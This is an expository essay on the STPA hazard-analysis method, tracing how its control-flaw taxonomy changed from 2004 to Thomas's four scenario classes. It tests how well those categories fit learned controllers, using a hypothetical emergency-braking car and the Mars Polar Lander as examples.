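# The STPA control-flaw taxonomy and how well it fits learning-based controllers

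## The control loop, hazard analysis and learned controllers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. An analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, works out which commands could be dangerous and in what circumstances, and then searches each loop for defects that could lead to those commands. Practitioners call these defects control flaws and sort them by where they occur in the loop: missing or wrong feedback, a controller with an inaccurate model of the system it controls, a faulty decision rule, or a valve or brake that does not carry out its command.

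STPA is based on a theory from *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), in which Nancy Leveson proposed that engineers treat accidents as a control problem. Aviation and other high-hazard industries now use STPA widely (*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, 2025), and researchers have recently begun to apply it to the most capable AI systems (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026).

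Leveson had in mind controllers that somebody specifies, such as software written to a list of requirements or an operator who follows procedures. Many controllers now contain learned components, whose behaviour developers fit to data or to a reward instead of writing it out. Four tests can help assess whether the flaw categories still work for these controllers. The categories pass on coverage if every failure fits at least one category, and on separation if no failure fits more than one. They pass on prompting if a category leads an analyst to the failure before it happens, and on remedy if it points to a fix.

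### Feedback control

A feedback control loop has four parts. The controller issues commands, an actuator turns each command into a physical effect on the controlled process, and a sensor measures that process and returns the reading to the controller. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller, the boiler valve is the actuator, the air is the controlled process and the thermometer is the sensor. If someone opens a window, the temperature falls, the reading falls with it, and the thermostat opens the valve.

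In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) distinguish a controller's process model from its control algorithm. The process model contains the controller's beliefs about what it controls and about the surroundings. The control algorithm is the rule for choosing an action based on those beliefs. The same distinction applies to people, for whom the usual terms are "mental model" and "procedure". A driver who thinks the car is in Park when it is in Reverse may follow a good rule and still hit the wall behind the car.

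From the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Leveson takes four conditions for controlling a system:

1. The controller needs at least one goal, such as a temperature to maintain.
2. It needs some means of changing what the system does.
3. It has to contain a model of the system, or itself be one.
4. It needs a way to find out what state the system is in.

John Thomas, Nancy Leveson's co-author on the *STPA Handbook*, calls the four conditions for controlling a process the goal, action, model and observability conditions. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) links each condition to a part of the control loop and attributes accidents to violations of them. The model condition is the hardest to apply to learned controllers because there may be no written model.

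A loop that meets all four conditions can still act too late. Leveson notes that an actuator may respond slowly to a command, the process takes time to change, and a sensor delivers readings only at intervals. During a delay of a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components and identifies how each could fail. Fault tree analysis, for instance, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. This approach suits components such as pipes and relays, but Leveson objects that in systems run by software, a loss can occur even when every component does what its designers intended.

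One of her examples is a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did this, as required. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. The design lacked the constraint that water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst flows to the reactor, and more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

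In Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Component failures still count as causes, as do outside disturbances and unplanned interactions between components that have not failed. In each case, the analyst asks why the control structure did not handle the cause.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how this applies to a control loop. Thomas traces the loss around the loop, from the physical process to the command. The lander's legs vibrated as they deployed during the descent, and footpad sensors passed on a momentary touchdown signal. The process model then wrongly indicated that the craft was on the ground, and the computer shut down the descent engines at a height Leveson and Thomas put at 40 metres. The vibration was within the design specification, the signal was required, and the software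 shut down the engines as specified.

Leveson and Thomas use "control" very broadly, to include redundancy, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture. Almost any accident involves inadequate control in this sense, so the theory is hard to refute, and the case for it depends on whether STPA finds things that other methods miss. They report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional techniques found, plus many more, at much lower cost. This sweeping claim comes from the method's own developers, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a smaller, more concrete result from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, by Google's account, an earlier analysis would have caught in time to prevent at least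 four major incidents.

STAMP's premise that accidents can happen without a component failure does at least fit learned controllers. A neural network that misses a pedestrian performs the same kind of arithmetic as it does on every other image, so an analyst who looks for a broken part will not find one.

### The four steps of STPA

To define the purpose of the analysis, stakeholders first name the losses they will not accept, such as deaths, damage, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. The analyst then identifies hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as system states or sets of conditions that, together with worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to a loss. Hazards should be things the designers can influence, such as the release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant, but not the wind. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint that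 the system must satisfy.

The second step is to model the control structure as a diagram, with commands running down and feedback running up. The diagram can include pilots, managers and regulators as well as machines. A downward arrow means only that a controller can send a command. Analysts examine later whether the command arrives and is obeyed.

In the third step the analyst goes through every command in the diagram and looks for unsafe control actions, those that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four types, here with an aircraft's automatic braking as the example:

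- **Not given.** The system does not brake during the landing roll.
- **Given.** The system brakes during a normal takeoff.
- **Mistimed.** The system brakes too late after touchdown. Commands given too early or in the wrong order also belong here.
- **Wrong duration.** The system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. This type applies only to commands that last for some time.

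Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". A safe command must start within one acceptable period and end within another, so control can go wrong because the command is missing, its content is wrong, or it starts or ends at the wrong time. The types are complete partly by definition, since the second also includes commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. The claim covers only the commands, and Thomas offers his diagram of their causes as a starting point that is not meant to be complete.

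An analyst writes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard it leads to. The context must describe the actual conditions. For example, the analyst writes "brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "brakes when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because the false belief is a cause, and the analyst identifies causes in the next step. An analyst can therefore identify the unsafe control actions of a neural network controller without knowing how it works internally.

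The fourth step of STPA is to find loss scenarios, which describe the causal factors that can lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard. A scenario may explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would not be carried out properly. The taxonomy of control flaws is part of this step.

Sources number the stages differently. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2016 lecture slides, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, number only the last two, as steps 1 and 2. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) lists five stages because it makes writing safety requirements a separate stage.

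### Learned components

To make a learned component, developers choose a structure with many adjustable values, called parameters, as well as the data and a measure of how good the outputs are. They then run a procedure that finds the component's rule by altering the parameters until the outputs score well on that measure.

A perception network turns raw sensor data into a description of the world. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) document one in unusual detail in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its detector is a version of YOLO, an established object-detection network, with about 7.5 million parameters. The team trained it on simulated images with every pedestrian's position marked, and set the system to ignore detections with a confidence below 0.448. Most of its requirements are rates. Within 50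 metres, for example, the detector may miss up to 7% of pedestrians, so it can miss a pedestrian and still meet the requirement.

A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy so as to increase the total reward it can expect. Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to brake for a pedestrian who may or may not cross the road. Every 0.1 seconds the policy receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps, and chooses strong, medium, weak or no braking. The reward at each step is

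$$r_t = -(\alpha d_t^2 + \beta)\,\Delta v_t \;-\; (\eta v_t^2 + \lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{collision}]$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, $\Delta v_t$ is the speed the car loses in that step, $v_t$ is its speed, and the last factor is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages braking too early, and the second penalises a collision, more heavily at higher speed. With the constants that Chae and colleagues chose, losing one metre per second costs 1.7 points at a distance of 40 metres and 0.125 at five metres, while a collision at 10 metres per second costs 101. Nothing else tells the policy what good braking is.

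They then ran 10,000 simulated trials at each of several times to collision. The policy avoided every collision when it had more than 1.5 seconds. With less time, some collisions occurred, which they attributed to cars going too fast for even full braking to prevent a collision. However, these results assume nearly perfect perception, because the simulator supplied the pedestrian's position with only slight noise.

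An end-to-end policy maps sensor data directly to control actions, with no designed estimate of the situation in between, so it has no boundary between perception and decision. Reinforcement learning is a training method, while "end-to-end" describes a structure, although Senczyszyn and colleagues tend to conflate the two. The braking policy above was trained by reinforcement learning but is not end-to-end, because it receives a position rather than an image.

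Hazard analysis also depends on whether a component keeps learning in use. A frozen component's parameters stay fixed after training, but it can still become unsafe through distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. For example, a detector trained on daylight images might be used on a wet night. Other components keep learning, and Senczyszyn and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning policies can change with new experience as one of the features that bear on safety. A hazard analysis of a frozen component goes out of date when the world changes. If the component keeps learning, the analysis can also go out of date because the controller has changed since the analyst examined it.

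Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to a simulated delivery drone, and their changes suggest where the method is hard to apply to a learned controller. They kept the definitions of losses and hazards and changed the unsafe control actions little. But they could not decompose the trained policy into a control structure, so they divided the drone's mission into phases instead. They also looked for loss scenarios by experiment, adding sensor noise, actuator lag and wind, whereas analysts using standard STPA reason from the control structure diagram.

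### An automatic emergency braking system

A hypothetical car has an automatic emergency braking system made up of a camera, a learned pedestrian detector and a braking policy trained by reinforcement learning, with both learned components frozen. The detector is like SMIRK's, and the policy is like the one Chae and colleagues trained. In SMIRK, a radar first has to report an object less than four seconds from collision, a second network checks that the camera image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules test the detector's result for plausibility before a conventional braking module acts. The hypothetical car has none of these, so its learned components control the brakes directly.

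The camera takes ten images a second. From each image, the detector outputs the position of any pedestrian and a confidence score. The braking policy uses the recent positions and the car's speed to select a level of braking. The brakes are the actuator, and the controlled process is the car's motion relative to the pedestrian, who may stop, turn back or start to run. The next image shows the result, and the loop begins again. The driver is a second controller, with a pedal and a separate view of the road.

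A minimal analysis of this system needs one loss, one hazard and one unsafe control action:

- **L-1:** A person is killed or injured.
- **H-1:** The car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian. [L-1]
- **UCA-1:** The braking policy does not brake when a pedestrian is in the path. [H-1]

The other types of unsafe control action are just as easy to fill in. The policy might brake hard on an empty road, brake too late, or release the brakes before the car has stopped. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as more severe than "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. But they judged that the driver could still brake if the system missed a pedestrian, while the driver would have no chance to counteract ghost braking.

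The label "missed pedestrian" covers both the failure to brake and one possible reason for it, which STPA treats separately. The unsafe control action, UCA-1, is the same whether glare washed out the image, the detector gave the pedestrian a score of 0.44 and the threshold removed the detection, or the policy had an accurate position but did not brake because early braking reduces reward. If the policy commands braking but the brakes do not respond, there is no unsafe control action, yet the car still reaches H-1.

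## The control-flaw categories and how they have changed since 2004

To find loss scenarios, an analyst needs some idea of how a control loop can go wrong. Leveson and Thomas have published several classifications of these control flaws since 2004. Most of the flaws appear in all of them, but the groups change, and a few flaws move between groups.

### Leveson's 2004 classification

The paper in which Leveson introduced STAMP contains a numbered outline of control flaws. Its three main categories concern the controller's commands, the execution of those commands, and feedback:

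1. Inadequate enforcement of constraints
   - 1.1 Hazards that nobody identified
   - 1.2 Inappropriate, ineffective or missing control actions for known hazards
     - 1.2.1 The control algorithm does not enforce the constraints
     - 1.2.2 Process models are inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect
     - 1.2.3 Controllers and decision makers do not coordinate adequately
2. Inadequate execution of control actions
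   - 2.1 Communication flaw
   - 2.2 Inadequate actuator operation
   - 2.3 Time lag
3. Inadequate or missing feedback
   - 3.1 The design does not provide it
   - 3.2 Communication flaw
   - 3.3 Time lag
   - 3.4 Inadequate sensor operation

A control algorithm can be wrong from the start, or someone can modify it wrongly. It can also become wrong because the process changes and the algorithm does not. Leveson calls this "asynchronous evolution", a term she takes from the ergonomist Jacques Leplat. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the same inertial reference software. Similarly, the designers of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to use pacemakers in children.

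Leveson emphasizes process models most, writing that accidents most often result from a mismatch between a controller's model and the actual state of the process, especially when no component has failed. She supports this with examples rather than a count. On the first flight of the Ariane 5, the attitude control software processed an error message as if it were flight data, so its model of the rocket's attitude became wrong and it issued an unsafe command. Models can also be wrong because they depend on measurements. An aircraft collision avoidance system calculates the distance to another aircraft from a radio message's round-trip time, and that estimate can be late or inaccurate.

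Coordination problems occur where two controllers share a process or work on either side of a boundary. Leveson cites Leplat's finding that 67% of technical incidents with material damage in the steel industry happened in areas where people worked on the same thing, although such areas were only a small part of the total. On feedback, she mentions accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved when it had not. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve.

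The outline has no category for the controlled process. Leveson discusses broken components and outside disturbances, but she traces them to inadequate constraints on design, manufacturing or maintenance. She applies the same outline to every level of control, including the organisations that develop a system. A flaw in creating a control algorithm is therefore also evidence of a control flaw in the development process. For a learned component, that process includes training.

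### The annotated control loop

In her 2011 book on STAMP, Leveson marked each flaw where it occurs on a diagram of the control loop. She regrouped them under controller operation, the behaviour of actuators and controlled processes, and coordination among controllers.

The diagram adds two places where things can go wrong. The first is the input from a higher-level controller, whose orders may be wrong or incomplete. For example, in 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots had a list of aircraft types that could not receive jam-resistant radio broadcasts, but the list left out Black Hawks, so the helicopter crews could not hear their broadcasts. The second is the controlled process. Its components can fail, and it can change over time, lack an input such as power, or meet a disturbance that the designers did not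 anticipate.

Leveson dropped the category for unidentified hazards. Leaving them out of a diagram makes sense because they have no location in the loop, but it reduces coverage. Coordination became a main category and feedback stopped being one, although the diagram still shows flaws at the sensor and along the feedback arrow. In the text, Leveson discusses feedback mainly as a reason process models become wrong.

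The treatment of time delays also changed. In 2004, Leveson wrote that a controller needs different *models* to cope with delays in different parts of the loop. The book repeats the passage almost unchanged but replaces models with *control algorithms*. Both versions are reasonable, because a controller can allow for a slow brake either by predicting where the car will be or by following a rule to brake earlier. But the change suggests that the boundary between process model and control algorithm was never sharp, even for controllers that engineers specified.

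*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) describes STPA as having two main steps, with analysts using the annotated loop in the second. In its example, the controller of an automatic train door closes the doors while a person is in the doorway. One possible cause is that the controller wrongly treats the doorway as clear. This could happen because a sensor failed, feedback was late or corrupted, or the design included no sensor for the doorway.

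The same report makes the search for hazardous control actions more systematic by treating the context of a command as a combination of conditions, such as a stopped train, no emergency, and doors not aligned with a platform. Analysts can list the combinations and check each one. They had no such procedure for finding causes, so they went around the diagram and wrote down whatever they could think of.

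### The lists in the 2018 handbook

Leveson and Thomas's handbook splits each of its two kinds of loss scenario, unsafe commands and poorly executed ones, into two parts. This makes four groups:

- **Controller behaviour.** The controller physically fails, has an inadequate control algorithm or process model, or receives an unsafe command from another controller.
- **Feedback and other information.** Information does not arrive or is inadequate, perhaps because a sensor does not exist, does not work, or cannot measure what the controller needs.
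- **Control path.** A command does not reach the actuator, the actuator responds badly, or the actuator responds to a command that nobody sent.
- **Controlled process.** The process receives a command but does not respond or responds wrongly, or it behaves as if it had received a command when it had not.

The handbook gives the controlled process its own group and adds physical failure of the controller. It also covers attackers, who might forge a sensor reading or block a command, and it separates wrong feedback from correct feedback that the controller misinterprets or ignores. Coordination no longer has its own heading, and conflicting commands now appear among the unsafe inputs to the controller, on the control path and at the controlled process.

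Leveson and Thomas list three kinds of inadequate control algorithm: the specified algorithm is flawed, its implementation is flawed, or it becomes inadequate over time. The first two apply only if somebody wrote a specification. In a footnote on tuning, Leveson and Thomas also treat some numerical settings as beliefs about the process, so the line between algorithm and model is unclear here too.

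The STPA Handbook warns analysts against listing isolated factors such as "wheel speed sensor failure". This is effectively a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that considers one component failure at a time, and it can miss how several factors combine. A scenario should explain how the factors lead to the unsafe control action.

The handbook's lists do not fully separate flaws even in a conventional braking computer, because one of its examples fits two groups. When an aircraft lands, its anti-skid system makes the wheel speed reading drop briefly to zero. The automatic brake controller then wrongly treats the aircraft as stationary and does not brake. Leveson and Thomas present this as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets. But their list of sensor problems also includes a zero reading from locked wheels on a moving aircraft, which they describe as correct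 but misleading information. The first placement suggests changing how the controller interprets the reading, while the second suggests giving it another measure of the aircraft's speed.

### Thomas's four scenario classes

The newer procedure is meant to make the search for causes depend less on what an analyst happens to think of. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, reports that practitioners found the older search ad hoc and wanted it to have the same fixed structure as unsafe control actions. He had presented a version of the new procedure by 2016, two years before the handbook appeared. He points out that its four classes match groups already in the handbook. The procedure adds a fixed wording that describes each class as a correct input to one part of the loop followed by an unsafe output from that part.

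For a command that is dangerous in a particular context, the classes are:

| Class | What is right | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller behaviour | An input correctly indicates the context | The controller gives the command anyway |
| 2. Feedback | The process really is in that context | The feedback does not adequately indicate it |
| 3. Control execution | The controller does not give the command | The process receives it |
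| 4. Process behaviour | The process does not receive the command | The process behaves as if it had |

In Classes 3 and 4, the controller gives no unsafe command, so the analyst reverses the unsafe control action and looks for another way the same result could occur. If the danger is a missing command, the controller gives the command in both classes, but in Class 3 the process does not receive it, and in Class 4 the process receives it but does not respond. Thomas provides similar wording for commands with the wrong timing or duration. Four types of unsafe control action and four classes make 16 templates, which analysts can fill in almost mechanically.

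*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), a second set of slides, describes the same classes but calls the flaws "inadequate" rather than "unsafe". In its method, analysts define a few broad scenarios, look for solutions, and add detail if they find none, so they may be able to fix a problem without working out every possible cause.

The groupings changed between versions as follows:

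| Source of the problem | 2004 outline | 2011 diagram | 2018 handbook | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified hazard | Own category | None | None | None |
| Controller's goals | None | None | None | Part of Class 1 |
| Control algorithm and process model | Under control actions | Under controller operation | Under controller behaviour | Part of Class 1 |
| Orders from other controllers | None | Under controller operation | Under controller behaviour | Part of Class 1 |
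| Feedback | Main category | Mostly under process model | Own group | Class 2 |
| Control path | Main category | Grouped with the process | Own group | Class 3 |
| Controlled process | None | Grouped with actuators | Own group | Class 4 |
| Coordination | Under control actions | Main category | Spread across groups | Spread across classes |

### The Mars Polar Lander in all four classes

Thomas demonstrates each class with an unsafe control action from the Mars Polar Lander, which hit the surface at about 80 km/h after an early engine shutdown. In this action, the thruster controller commands the thrusters off while the lander is in the air.

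In the feedback class, the lander is in the air but the touchdown feedback does not indicate this. Thomas works out how that could happen if no part failed. A sensor that meets its specification outputs "touchdown" only when vibration exceeds some threshold, so the analyst can ask the engineers what could make the footpads vibrate that much in the air. Possible answers include leg deployment and the forces from the parachute opening. The analyst needs only the sensor's specification and people who know the lander, both available before launch.

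To prevent this scenario, the software could ignore touchdown signals until late in the descent or filter out very short ones. Engineers could also choose a sensor that does not rely on vibration, or use the radar altimeter as a second source.

In the controller behaviour class, the touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air, but the controller shuts down the engines anyway. A mechanical interlock could prevent this, as could a software rule that blocks shutdown without an active landing signal. Thomas says the real software lacked this rule and that the omission contributed to the crash. He argues that an analyst who thinks only about failures could easily overlook it. Vibration can affect all the legs at once without any sensor failing, but such an analyst might see that all three touchdown sensors have to agree, put the chance of three simultaneous failures at one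 in a billion, and look no further.

On this account, the loss belongs to two classes. If the missing rule contributed, no landing signal was active when the engines shut down. The feedback was wrong when the legs vibrated but had become correct by the time the controller gave the shutdown command.

In the control execution class, the controller does not give the command but the lander receives it. Thomas gives no causes specific to the lander, but some from his other projects would fit. Another controller might send the command, or the system might store an old command and carry it out late. In the process behaviour class, the thrusters never receive the command but stop working anyway, for example because they run out of fuel. Neither class played a part in the loss as Thomas describes it, but before launch an analyst would have had no reason to leave them out.

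### Whether the classes are exhaustive and exclusive

One pass around a control loop involves the true state of the process, the feedback, the command, the command that the process receives, and what the process then does. Suppose an analyst marks each of these 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The true state always counts as 1, because it is simply the context that the analyst is considering. If the process ends up behaving dangerously, the sequence is

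$$(1,\; f,\; u,\; r,\; 0)$$

where $f$ is the feedback, $u$ is the controller's command and $r$ is what the process receives. A sequence that starts at 1 and ends at 0 must drop from 1 to 0 at least once. Each place where it can drop corresponds to one of the four classes, so every dangerous outcome falls into at least one.

There are eight possible sequences:

| Feedback ($f$) | Command ($u$) | Received ($r$) | Classes that apply |
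|:-:|:-:|:-:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Feedback |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Controller behaviour |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Control execution |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Process behaviour |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Feedback and control execution |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Feedback and process behaviour |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Feedback and process behaviour |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Controller behaviour and process behaviour |

Half of them fall into two classes, so the classes are not exclusive. For example, the detector in the automatic braking system might stop detecting a pedestrian while the policy still commands braking based on the pedestrian's earlier positions. If the command then fails to reach the brakes, both feedback and control execution have failed. An analyst could assign the case to a single class by counting only the last failure, but this would hide the detector's mistake, which could cause an accident on another occasion.

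The classes overlap more when a controller has several inputs. Thomas specifies that in Class 1 one input correctly indicates the context, but he assumes nothing about the others. If a car's radar reports a pedestrian correctly and its camera does not, a failure to brake can belong to both controller behaviour and feedback. Thomas therefore stops the Class 1 analysis at the edge of the controller. The analyst records which other input could have caused the command, then examines the source of that input under Class 2. The classes are therefore best understood as a guide to where to look for causes rather than a way to sort accidents.

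The argument for exhaustiveness applies only to contexts that the analyst has written down, so it does not cover unidentified hazards, which had their own category in 2004. It also requires that each signal can be clearly judged right or wrong. Thomas suggests that his formal structure could support mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof would show that the templates cover the loop the analyst drew, but not that the analyst drew it correctly.

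### What can go wrong inside the controller

For Class 1, Thomas offers two ways to work out why the controller would make this decision. The quicker way is to ask people who know the system, which took less than 15 minutes on one real project. The more rigorous way is to go through the six parts of a general controller model. The table applies these parts to Thomas's train door, in a hypothetical case where the door sensor correctly detects a person but the controller closes the doors anyway.

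| Part of the controller | What could explain the unsafe command |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | The design makes the controller responsible for closing the doors on time, whatever else happens. |
| Control algorithm | The rule closes the doors after a fixed wait and does not check the doorway. |
| Process model | The controller's stored information indicates that the doorway is clear. |
| Interpretation | The controller treats a brief sensor signal as noise and does not update its process model. |
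| Internal state | The controller is in a maintenance mode that disables the door sensor. |
| Other inputs | The driver sends a command to close the doors, and it overrides the sensor. |

Responsibilities include the end states a controller is supposed to bring about. In 2004, Leveson listed a goal as one of the conditions for control, but neither her classifications nor the handbook's list of controller flaws had a separate category for goals. Thomas notes that responsibilities can be fixed in the design, assigned while the system runs, or developed by the controller itself. Responsibilities are a useful addition for learned controllers because a controller can pursue the wrong goal even if it has accurate information.

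Interpretation is also treated separately. Thomas thinks it is not enough to say that a controller has a false belief, because engineers cannot prevent the belief without knowing where it came from. The controller may never have updated its process model, or it may have updated it incorrectly, at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time. These possibilities match the four types of unsafe control action. In each case, engineers then look for the cause, which may be an input that belongs under Class 2.

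For the Mars Polar Lander, Thomas imagines a design in which the controller stops using the touchdown input after any fault during descent, so a correct input has no effect. Engineers could provide a way to clear the fault, let the controller continue with two of its three sensors, or use the radar altimeter as a backup.

The six parts overlap more than the four classes do. In the train door example, a false belief that the doorway is clear and the decision to dismiss a signal as noise are two stages of one explanation.

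### Evidence for the newer procedure

Thomas, who developed the procedure, reports that it has found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked in every application so far. His slides support this with a list of 14 talks, theses and projects from 2016 to 2024. He is a named author of four, and six are theses or dissertations from MIT, where he works. The slides also describe catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that analysts caught after certification but just before operation, and flaws that would have caused large software outages about a week later. The slides do not identify the systems or give the number of scenarios each method found.

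Even if every report is accurate, the four classes may not be the reason for the new findings, because a second team that spends weeks on a system will probably find something the first team missed, whatever method it uses. A better test would be to give several teams the same system, some using the new procedure and some the old one, and have independent experts judge the results. The same experiment could test Thomas's claim that the new procedure gives more consistent results and depends less on who performs the analysis. He acknowledges that it has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform.

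### Four tests of transfer

The history of the categories makes it possible to state the four tests more precisely.

- **Coverage:** A single failure that fits no category is enough for the categories to fail this test.
- **Separation:** Two analysts who know the same facts should put a failure in the same single category. If the answer depends on where each of them drew the edge of the controller, the categories fail.
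- **Prompting:** Good evidence comes from analysts who do not already know about the failure, because almost any category looks helpful in hindsight.
- **Remedy:** The fix has to be something that engineers can change and that would make the failure less likely.

A classification can pass some of these tests and fail others. A single category called "something went wrong in the control loop" would have perfect coverage and separation, but it would not help anyone find or fix a problem. A long checklist might help people find and fix problems even if its entries overlap and leave gaps.

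The four classes cover the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, but they don't separate cleanly in this case because the loss fits two of them. Both of those classes suggest practical remedies. Thomas's demonstration makes it plausible that the feedback class would have led engineers to the vibration problem. But it is weak evidence that the classes prompt engineers to find flaws in advance, because he worked through the example after the crash.

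### The argument that the classes transfer easily

There is a simple argument that the four classes should work for learned controllers without any changes:

1. The classes concern only the state of the process and the signals that pass between parts of the loop.
2. Whether a signal is right or wrong does not depend on how anyone made the part that produced it.
3. A learned controller receives inputs and gives commands, as any other controller does.
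4. In any such loop, dangerous behaviour requires at least one step where something right leads to something wrong.
5. Therefore, every dangerous failure involving a learned controller falls into at least one class.

This argument is sound if, as before, the analyst has identified the hazard and drawn the loop correctly. The second premise needs care because a signal may be clear to one receiver and unclear to another. A person might easily see a pedestrian in a dark image that a neural network cannot interpret, and analysts could disagree about whether that image "adequately indicates" the pedestrian. The taxonomy covers the failure either way, under controller behaviour if the image is adequate and under feedback if it is not.

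But the argument establishes only coverage. A controller that chose its commands by tossing a coin would also satisfy all the premises, yet the classes would offer little insight into how it worked.

The class of a flaw depends on how the analyst draws the control loop. In the automatic braking system, a missed pedestrian is a Class 2 failure if analysts treat the learned detector as part of the feedback path, and a Class 1 failure if they treat it as part of the controller. An end-to-end policy avoids this choice only because it has no separate detector.

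Prompting questions are useful only if someone can answer them. Experts on a conventional controller can often explain why it would give a command, because somebody wrote the rule. The developers of a learned braking policy know the reward and the training data, but they may not know why the policy brakes weakly in one situation and strongly in another. The six-part controller model may not help either, since a trained network need not have separate parts for beliefs, interpretation and decisions. Some causes also lie outside the operating loop, in the data and the training process, so researchers have proposed extensions for machine learning.

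Only some remedies for flaws in hand-written controllers carry over to learned ones. For the Mars Polar Lander, engineers could have added a software rule that blocked engine shutdown without an active landing signal. A learned policy has no equivalent line of code to edit. Its developers can change the data or the reward and retrain it, but they then have to check whether the new policy behaves as intended. A mechanical interlock, however, would work the same way with either kind of controller.

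## Inadequate feedback and learned perception

Leveson and Thomas list several ways in which feedback can fail to arrive, or can arrive but be inadequate. For the emergency braking car, with a pedestrian in its path, the sub-cases would look like this:

| Group | Sub-case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not received | The sensor sends a signal that never arrives | A loose connector cuts off the images |
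| Not received | The sensor sends nothing | The camera loses power |
| Not received | Nothing reaches the sensor | A parked van hides the pedestrian |
| Not received | The design does not include the information | No signal warns the policy that an image is unreadable |
| Received but inadequate | A good signal arrives late or corrupted | Images reach the detector half a second late |
| Received but inadequate | The sensor responds badly | The camera overexposes the image in low sun |
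| Received but inadequate | The sensor cannot measure what the controller needs | An ordinary camera cannot show a pedestrian on an unlit road |

None of these examples involves a mistake by the learned detector. Suppose the camera records a clear image of the pedestrian, and the detector receives it intact but outputs nothing. An analyst could describe this as a sensor that responds badly, or as one that cannot measure what the controller needs. Another analyst might call it correct feedback that the controller misinterprets, which the handbook lists as a flaw in the controller.

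The sub-cases also rely on a specification. The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensor had one, so an analyst could trace a false signal back to vibration. A pedestrian detector has no comparable specification. SMIRK's requirements limit how many pedestrians the detector may miss but do not identify which ones, so an analyst cannot trace an empty output back to the kind of image that causes it.

### Sensor or controller

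Where the analyst puts the detector affects more than the name of the flaw:

| | Detector counts as part of the sensor | Detector counts as part of the controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw** | The sensor responds badly | The controller misinterprets correct feedback |
| **Scenario class** | Feedback | Controller behaviour |
| **Likely owner** | The supplier of the camera and detector | The team that builds the braking function |
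| **Remedies it suggests** | A second type of sensor, or a better detector | A braking policy that tolerates gaps in detection |

The categories therefore fail the separation test unless analysts agree on a boundary beforehand. The same problem arises for one misleading reading in the handbook's anti-skid example, but here it arises for every mistake the detector makes.

Researchers who study automated driving usually keep perception apart from decisions. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the sensors and the perception software as a single block and write the car's response as

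$$R = DP(\mathcal{W} + \mathcal{E})$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of real objects around the car, $\mathcal{E}$ is the perception error and $DP$ is the driving policy. They stress that neither side is adequate or inadequate alone, since a policy may cope with some errors and not with others. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, define a perception task as a function $T$ that gives the true answer for each input. A component $C$ misperceives an input $x$ whenever $C(x) \neq T(x)$, whatever the car does next.

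Their definition suggests drawing the controller's boundary at the first signal that describes the controlled process in terms someone can check against the scene, such as "pedestrian 18 metres ahead". An array of pixel values does not qualify. In the emergency braking car, the boundary therefore runs between the detector and the policy, and a missed pedestrian is a feedback flaw. The analyst should draw the detector as its own box between the camera and the policy, so that nobody replaces a working camera. An end-to-end policy contains no such signal, so the controller begins at the image and the same miss is a controller flaw. The labels differ because engineers can test and replace the detector separately only in the first car.

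The rule also helps with the anti-skid example. The wheels had stopped turning, so the reading was true and the controller misinterpreted it. The feedback design was also flawed because it lacked an independent measure of the aircraft's speed, and an analyst can record both flaws.

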